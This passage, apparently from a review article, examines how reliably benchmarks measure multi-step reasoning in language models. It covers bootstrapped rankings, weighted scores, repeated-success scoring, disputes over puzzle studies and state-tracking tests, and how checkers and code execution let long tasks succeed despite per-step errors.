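A tester can show how fragile a ranking is by bootstrapping it. This means drawing a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, then recalculating every model's score and rank. After thousands of draws, the tester can report that a model came between, say, seventh and tenth in 95% of them. Every model must get the same questions in each draw, so that an unusually easy draw helps them all.

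The tester should draw whole questions rather than individual steps, because the steps within a run are not independent. Treating 100 runs of 30 steps as 3,000 separate results would make the scores look far more precise than they are. If each model attempts a question several times, those attempts should also stay together. It also makes sense to draw from each depth separately to keep the mix of depths the same.

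Bootstrapping can't make up for a shortage of deep questions, and it shows no uncertainty when a model gets a perfect score. In Sánchez's audit, for example, every model got all eight two-hop questions right when it had only the necessary files. Every resample of those eight would also give 100%, even though a model with a true accuracy of about 70% would get eight out of eight around 5% of the time. Bootstrapping also doesn't detect systematic faults, such as a token limit that is too low, because every resample contains the same fault.

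Weights increase the noise when they concentrate a score on a few questions. In *Revitalizing Saturated Benchmarks*, Etzine, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) chose weights to spread models' scores further apart. They had a small model, Mistral 7B, answer each question twice, once normally and once with the right answer included in the prompt, and had GPT-4 judge the reasoning. They used the results to sort the questions into up to 16 groups. An optimisation program then gave each group a weight between 0.1 and 2.0, with higher weights for groups on which other models' scores differed most.

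On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the new weights widened the range of scores from 0.79–0.95 to 0.46–0.86. But the 159 highest-weighted questions, 14% of the test, carry about 72% of the total weight. This makes the weighted score roughly as noisy as a plain average over 290 questions instead of the full 1,166. Each model's standard error about doubles, which offsets much of the benefit of the wider range.

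These weights also reversed a ranking. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, Mixtral 8x7B beat Llama 3.1 8B by 0.70 to 0.69 on plain accuracy, but Llama was ahead on the weighted score. Etzine and colleagues suggest that Mixtral is better at the simpler questions. A difference of 0.01 is weak evidence for that, and these models are now several generations old. A more basic weakness is that weights chosen to widen the gaps between models' scores will exaggerate any difference, including one caused by faulty questions. Tao and colleagues' rebuilt questions also widened the spread, but by making more of the hops necessary.

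Testers can best guard against arbitrary weights by publishing accuracy at every depth, with the number of questions and an uncertainty interval for each. Readers can then apply weights that match their own tasks and see whether two models' accuracy curves cross or only run close together. A single rank is still a useful summary if the tester chose the weights before seeing the results.

### A score that requires repeated success

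A pass on Turing Machine Bench requires 30 correct steps in a row. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, applies a similarly strict rule to questions that don't involve a chain of steps. It tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

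The main score is the share of families that a model gets completely right. This requires 16 correct answers, from four attempts at each of a family's four prompts (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% on the family score.

This stricter score also separates the models more. The top five models score within about two points of one another on single attempts, but their family scores range from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

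As with a chain, if every answer had an independent chance p of being right, a model would get all 16 right with probability p^16. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, and 0.978^16 is about 70%. Its actual score of 92.4% is much higher, so its errors must be concentrated in a few families. It answers most families reliably and has trouble with about ten. Clustered errors also make scores on chains higher than they would be if errors were independent.

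The relevant sample size is 136 families, not 544 prompts or thousands of answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the researchers calculated their intervals by resampling whole families 10,000 times. By a rough calculation that treats the models' results as independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's 11.9-point lead over Gemini 4 Carbon is unlikely to be due to chance, but Gemini's 6.8-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 could be.

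The family score does not measure multi-hop reasoning, although the arithmetic is similar. No answer depends on an earlier one, as it would in a chain, so a mistake on the first attempt does not affect the other 15. A model could answer every simple question reliably and still lose track of a long calculation. Another could answer a few odd questions about pictures inconsistently but follow links between documents very reliably.

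Rojas points out that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on a single attempt could fail most multi-step tasks if its errors compound. If errors are independent, this would take about 17 steps at 96% accuracy and 35 at 98%. But these percentages are not good estimates of per-step accuracy in ordinary chains. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts, so the test contains more difficult cases than a typical task. Visual perception errors also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and most multi-hop tests contain no pictures.

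Requiring a model to solve each problem repeatedly would still be useful for testing chains. One model might solve the same half of all ten-step problems every time, while another might solve each problem on about half of its attempts. Both would have the same average accuracy at that depth. With four attempts at each problem, the first model would get all four right on 50% of the problems and the second on about 6%.

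## Whether more reasoning, tools or training prevents the drop

Accuracy may fall with depth because of a fixed limit in language models, or because of how long they reason, what tools they have and what they practised in training. The best-known case for a fixed limit is *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. The researchers tested models on four puzzles that can be made bigger without changing the rules, and reported that even reasoning models solved almost none of them once the puzzles were big enough.

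### The dispute over four puzzles

In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces on a line trade places. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

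Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning. They allowed up to 64,000 tokens, analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and used a program to check every move. On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but every model failed on large ones. As puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to use fewer tokens, although most of the tokens allowed were still unused. Including the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt did not help.

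*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, points out that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. A boat that holds three cannot get six or more pairs across, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted models as failing these puzzles. The objection is correct, but it does not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

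Lawsen also argued that the models either reached the length limit on their answers or stopped before reaching it. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models did this with very high accuracy, although there were too few trials for reliable figures.

The length limit is a weak explanation for the Tower of Hanoi results. An early version of the reply assumed that models list all their moves again at every step, which would reach the 64,000-token limit at six or seven disks. The corrected version allows ten tokens per move, so 12 disks would need about 41,000 tokens. Most models failed before nine disks, which need only about 5,000. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the puzzle with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer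 was cut off.

Models may still have chosen to stop early, but the program test doesn't show that they could have finished. The Tower of Hanoi program is a standard textbook exercise, and a model can write it without being able to make hundreds of moves correctly. The test does suggest that supplying the method made no difference because the models probably knew it already.

### How a steady error rate can look like a collapse

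Each extra disk in Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves. If a model has the same chance of getting every move right, each extra disk therefore roughly squares its chance of solving the puzzle. These are the results for a model that gets 99.5% of moves right:

| Disks | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves needed | 31 | 63 | 127 | 255 | 511 | 1,023 |
| Chance of no mistakes, % | 86 | 73 | 53 | 28 | 8 | 0.6 |

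This looks like a collapse between seven and ten disks, although the model is no worse at any single move. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) calculates that the number of moves grows in proportion to the number of blocks in Blocks World, and roughly with the square of the number of pieces in Checker Jumping. The same error rate would therefore produce a much gentler decline in those puzzles.

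A steady error rate does not explain everything that Shojaee and colleagues found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves before its first mistake with ten disks, but fewer than 50 with 12. At a steady rate, the number of disks would not affect when the first mistake occurs. The model also solved nearly every five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed the 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models saw few examples of River Crossing in training.

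### Retesting the puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position the model had reached. This removed the limit on answer length, but the model still had trouble at around eight disks, where it has to make 255 moves without a mistake. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks on and often moving the same disks back and forth.

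The River Crossing results were very different once the researchers removed the impossible puzzles. Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four, which takes up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves was therefore a poor guide to difficulty.

Another test suggests that difficulty depends on more than the number of steps. Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert (2025), in *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners*, gave o3-mini facts about how regions relate to one another, such as one touching or lying inside another. It got 90% of questions right with a single chain of nine facts, 48% when it had to combine two such chains to rule out every answer but one, and 30% when it had to combine three. If it had a 90% chance of handling each chain correctly,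 it would have scored 81% with two chains and 73% with three. But each of these chains was probably harder to follow than the single chain, because it left several possibilities open instead of settling the answer by itself.

The original study is still evidence that early-2025 reasoning models made mistakes when carrying out long procedures, even when they had the method, but it doesn't establish a fixed limit. GPT-5, released two months later, could add up more than 2,000 numbers in one turn. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a 2025 model, so its results are a poor guide to how late-2026 models would do on these puzzles.

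### Whether written reasoning hurts on longer chains

Ikramullah, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Collapses*, a two-page study presented at the AAAI conference, conclude that written reasoning helps a little on short chains and often hurts on longer ones. They tested five models on CLUTRR's family puzzles and on ProofWriter, a set of logic questions. One prompt asked only for the answer, and the other allowed intermediate steps. On CLUTRR, the second prompt raised GPT-5's accuracy by ten points at two steps, but the advantage then disappeared. On ProofWriter, GPT-5 did worse with it at every depth from two steps on:

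| GPT-5 on ProofWriter, % correct | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only for the answer | 60 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Allowed to write intermediate steps | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 reasons before it answers by default, and Ikramullah and colleagues do not say whether they changed this setting. If they left it on, GPT-5 was reasoning under both prompts, and the comparison would show the effect of asking for extra written steps in the final answer, not the effect of reasoning.

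The scores of 0% are probably grading failures. ProofWriter questions have only two or three possible answers, so random guessing would be right at least a third of the time. Two other models, DeepSeek-32B and GLM-4.5-Air, scored 0% under both prompts at every depth in the table. The researchers reduced each response to a single label, and a grader that can't find the label in a long response would produce scores like these.

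The sample is also very small. Each data set had 100 questions spread over five depths, so at most 20 per depth. Every score is a multiple of ten, so there may have been only ten questions per depth. If so, GPT-5's gain on CLUTRR was a single question. This is much weaker evidence than the Omanic results, in which chain of thought clearly helped on four-hop questions.

### A proposed ceiling at about 30 steps

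*The Deterministic Horizon* makes the stronger claim that the transformer's design limits how long a model can keep exact track of a changing state. In its main task, a model must put 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. Each of the 12 models fell to 50% accuracy at a depth between 19 and 31. GPT-4o solved 88% of puzzles that needed up to 10 swaps, 43% of those that needed 21 to 30, and 7% of those that needed more than 50.

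On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models scored 17% to 42% by reasoning and 76% to 94% with a tool. But the tool was an exact solver that took the starting and target orders and returned the whole solution, so the model only had to call it and report the result. The gap therefore measures the benefit of handing over the entire problem. The paper acknowledges that a less reliable tool would help less.

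The paper explains the decline with an error rate that rises as the chain gets longer. For GPT-4o, the estimated rate at step d is 0.02 + 0.001d, so it starts at about 2% and reaches 4% by step 20. The chance of completing m steps without an error is then at most:

e^(−0.02m − 0.0005m(m + 1))

This falls to 50% at about 22 steps, compared with about 35 if the error rate stayed at 2%. The formula matches GPT-4o's actual horizon, but the researchers estimated its two numbers from GPT-4o's results, so the match is not an independent test.

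A rising error rate also doesn't show that the cause is architectural. The paper derives an upper limit on how much information one attention layer can read at once. For a network of roughly GPT-3's size, the limit is about 18,400 bits, while an arrangement of 16 items takes only 44 bits. The limit is therefore about 400 times too high to explain the failures. The paper acknowledges this and suggests instead that attention spreads more thinly as the model writes more. The researchers measured this spreading in open models, but it accounts for only about 11% of the rise in the error rate. They did not measure the decline in attention to key tokens that would have to explain the rest.

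The training evidence is limited to one small model. After Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on 5,000 worked solutions, its accuracy on the deeper puzzles rose from 18.4% to 19.3%, less than the variation between repeated runs. A larger model or much more training might have led to more improvement.

The test of longer reasoning was also weak. The researchers added a few sentences to the prompt to encourage the models to take more steps, which raised scores by about one point. They ran o3 and o3-mini at medium effort, and they describe the reasoning models' horizons as lower bounds.

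Other results suggest that the horizon depends on both a model's architecture and how it reasons. The deepest horizon, 31, belongs to o3-mini, which the paper describes as smaller than o3 (29) and Claude Opus 4.5 (27). The paper reports that horizons grow with the square root of a network's width, but it tested this on only four open models, and their total size explains the results at least as well.

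Llama 3.3 70B, one of those four, has results that are hard to reconcile. Its reported horizon is 28, compared with 22 for GPT-4o, but it solved fewer of the puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps (24.6% against 28.3%). For both results to be right, Llama would have to be ahead of GPT-4o up to 28 swaps and then fall well behind it.

### What targeted training achieved

Ai2's *StateBench*, published in November 2026 by a non-profit research institute, is a better test of what training and architecture each contribute. It asks models to follow a long list of changes and report the final values. Its four levels differ in the kind of change they allow:

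| Level | What happens to a value | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It never changes | A birth date |
| 2 | A new value replaces the old one | A thermostat setting |
| 3 | A change adds to the current value | The score in a game |
| 4 | Two values can trade places | A ball under one of several cups that a magician keeps swapping |

The researchers made the three easier versions of each list from the hardest one, so all four have the same number of variables and changes, but they differ in how many of those changes matter. The accompanying paper, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), measured the share of steps at which altering a value could affect the final result. The median was 8% for the first two levels and about 75% for the other two. In a list of 1,000 thermostat settings, for example, only the last setting matters, so the list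 is not a 1,000-hop chain.

The researchers trained small models (275 million parameters) from scratch on lists of 8 to 256 changes, then tested them on lists of up to 64,000. They compared transformers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that updates a fixed-size memory as it reads:

| Design | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Learned the training lengths, but lost accuracy on longer lists | Failed on longer lists | Did not fully learn even the training lengths |
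| Gated DeltaNet | Accurate up to 64,000 changes | Accurate up to 64,000 changes | Learned the training lengths, but lost accuracy on longer lists |

Transformers with the usual method of encoding word positions stayed accurate on lists up to about ten times as long as those in training, while transformers without it got worse as soon as the lists were longer than in training. On level 4, Gated DeltaNet also stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length, but only in a version that can reverse the sign of part of its memory.

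Sign reversal helps because it lets the update swap two stored values. Before writing anything new, Gated DeltaNet multiplies its memory by I − βkkᵀ (omitting a factor that lets old information fade). I is the matrix that leaves the memory unchanged, k is a vector of length 1 that the network computes, and β sets the strength of the change. Setting β to 1 erases whatever the memory holds in direction k, while setting it to 2 reverses the sign of that content. If β = 2 and k is (1, −1)/√2, the update turns the pair (a, b) into (b, a).

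A model whose design allows this in principle still has to learn it. Ai2's Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model that combines attention with the sign-reversing version of Gated DeltaNet, had no special training on these lists and did no better than guessing on level 4 at any length. Much smaller models with the same combination learned level 4 after direct training. A researcher who tested only Olmo Hybrid could easily have mistaken this lack of training for an architectural limit.

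Wording also affected accuracy. Small pretrained models were nearly perfect on level 1 when the list was written as "magic numbers" hidden in ordinary text, a format from an older test, but were close to chance when the same list was about spreadsheet cells.

The researchers also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna. All did well on the first two levels. On the other two levels, accuracy fell to around zero once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, very roughly several hundred to a few thousand changes. That is far more than 31 steps, although the tasks differ and accuracy falls below 50% well before it reaches zero. So current models can still lose track of a long series of changes, but apparently much later than the proposed ceiling implies.

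### How long tasks succeed despite errors

By late 2026, models were completing work that seems to need far longer chains. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the difficulty of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Anthropic and OpenAI released the proofs in November, both with versions that the proof checker Lean can verify. Models working as agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

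These results are compatible with errors accumulating, because a model that detects a mistake can go back and try something else. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning on medium-sized puzzles often explored wrong solutions before reaching the right one.

The benefit depends heavily on how many mistakes get caught. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. A checker looks at every step, never rejects a correct one, and lets the model retry any step it rejects, with the same 95% chance each time. If the checker catches a share c of the errors, the chance that an accepted step is correct is:

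p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

Raising this to the 100th power gives the chance of completing the whole task correctly:

| Errors caught, % | 0 | 50 | 90 | 99 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly, % | 0.6 | 7 | 59 | 95 | 100 |

Lean is close to the last column because it accepts a proof only if every inference follows. It can't check whether the formal statement is the one the mathematician intended, so people still have to. Software tests catch many errors but miss others, so they belong somewhere in the middle.

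Checking early also saves work. With a perfect checker, the same model needs about 105 step attempts if it checks after every step, and about 167 if it checks after every ten steps and redoes all ten after an error. If it can check only the finished task and has to start again after each failure, it needs about 17,000.

External memory also helps, because when a file or program keeps the exact current state, the model doesn't have to recover it from thousands of words of its own earlier work. Under the formula in *The Deterministic Horizon*, preventing the error rate from rising would extend GPT-4o's horizon from about 22 steps to 35, which is useful but much less than the gain from a good checker.

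A model that can run code can also avoid most of the steps. The program that Lawsen asked for prints all 32,767 moves of the 15-disk puzzle, but the model has to get only a few lines right. A short program could process StateBench's lists of changes just as easily. For tasks like these, the decline in unaided accuracy matters mainly when the model can't run code or doesn't do so.

Success on long tasks is still not routine. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems and published solutions or progress on 372 of them (about 9%). A famous proof shows that a model can complete a very long piece of reasoning, but not how often it would succeed on similar problems.

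Retrying also helps only if the model has a real chance of doing better the next time. Several of gpt-oss-120b's failed hash calculations went wrong at the same point, so more attempts alone might not have fixed them. Many questions about facts in documents have no checker like Lean to catch mistakes. If a model picks a different person with the same name at the second hop, every later look-up can succeed and the answer will still be wrong.
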